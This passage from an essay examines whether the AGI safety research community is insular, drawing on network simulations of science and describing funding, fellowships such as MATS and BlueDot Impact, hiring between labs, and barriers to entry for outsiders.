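Nobody has fitted either set of simulations to AI research. Some questions in AGI safety might fall within the narrow range where isolation helps, because there is little data on how a far more capable model would behave. But Ahmed and colleagues found that members of the AGI safety community form close-knit networks, which don't resemble a ring. An idea that outsiders reject can survive in such networks, while a mistake by a respected insider spreads quickly. The model in *Testimonial Norms* also suggests that when scientists can misunderstand one another, insular communities make discoveries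 sooner but pass them on less accurately. That would hinder the use of AGI safety methods elsewhere.

The simulations support separate funding and jobs more strongly than they support having the two communities read different work. A funder who pays a few people to continue with an unpopular approach has much the same effect as a stubborn researcher in the model, and those people can still read everything their critics write. Such funding would also address Christiano's worry about reviewers who judge AGI safety research by its usefulness for cars.

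### Who gets in

The AGI safety community has put a lot of effort into recruitment. Some people complain that it is cliquish, but even if it is unfriendly to critics, it can still be fairly easy to join. MATS, a fellowship programme, pays newcomers a stipend to work with experienced researchers for several months, and has trained more than 400 people since late 2021. Several thousand others have taken online courses from BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, many of them while working an ordinary job.

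Companies have also looked beyond their own staff. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of Superalignment invited successful machine-learning researchers to join even if they had never worked on alignment. In the two years to July 2026, Shah and Farquhar's team advised on more than 70 pieces of external research. These efforts suggest that the field wants newcomers, which counts against the strongest version of the charge.

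The routes into the field are less varied than they appear. Coefficient Giving has funded both MATS and BlueDot Impact, so the same donor may pay for a person's first course, fellowship and research grant. Senior staff also move between a few companies. Dylan Scandinaro, for example, went from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team.

Practical barriers can also keep people out of AI safety. Fellowships are competitive, and many require months in Berkeley or London, which is difficult for someone with children or a visa problem. In a comment on Shah and Farquhar's post, a systems integration engineer who had spent years on a theory of alignment said they were interested but unsure where they fit in. A computer science PhD student has a much clearer path than a lawyer or nurse with relevant experience, who may find none.

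Self-selection may matter more than any of these barriers. If people choose a field based on what they already care about, as Krakovna suggested, a fellowship could treat every applicant fairly and still admit people who mostly agree with one another. Making the application easier wouldn't do much to change this, but recruiting at FAccT or among vehicle-safety engineers might.

The available figures mostly count how many people enter, which doesn't show how insular the community is. A better test would be to record what applicants worked on before, compare acceptance rates across fields, and check a few years later whether those from outside had stayed. A fairness researcher who wants to study deception can apply to the same fellowships as anyone else, but no one seems to have published how many do or how many get in.
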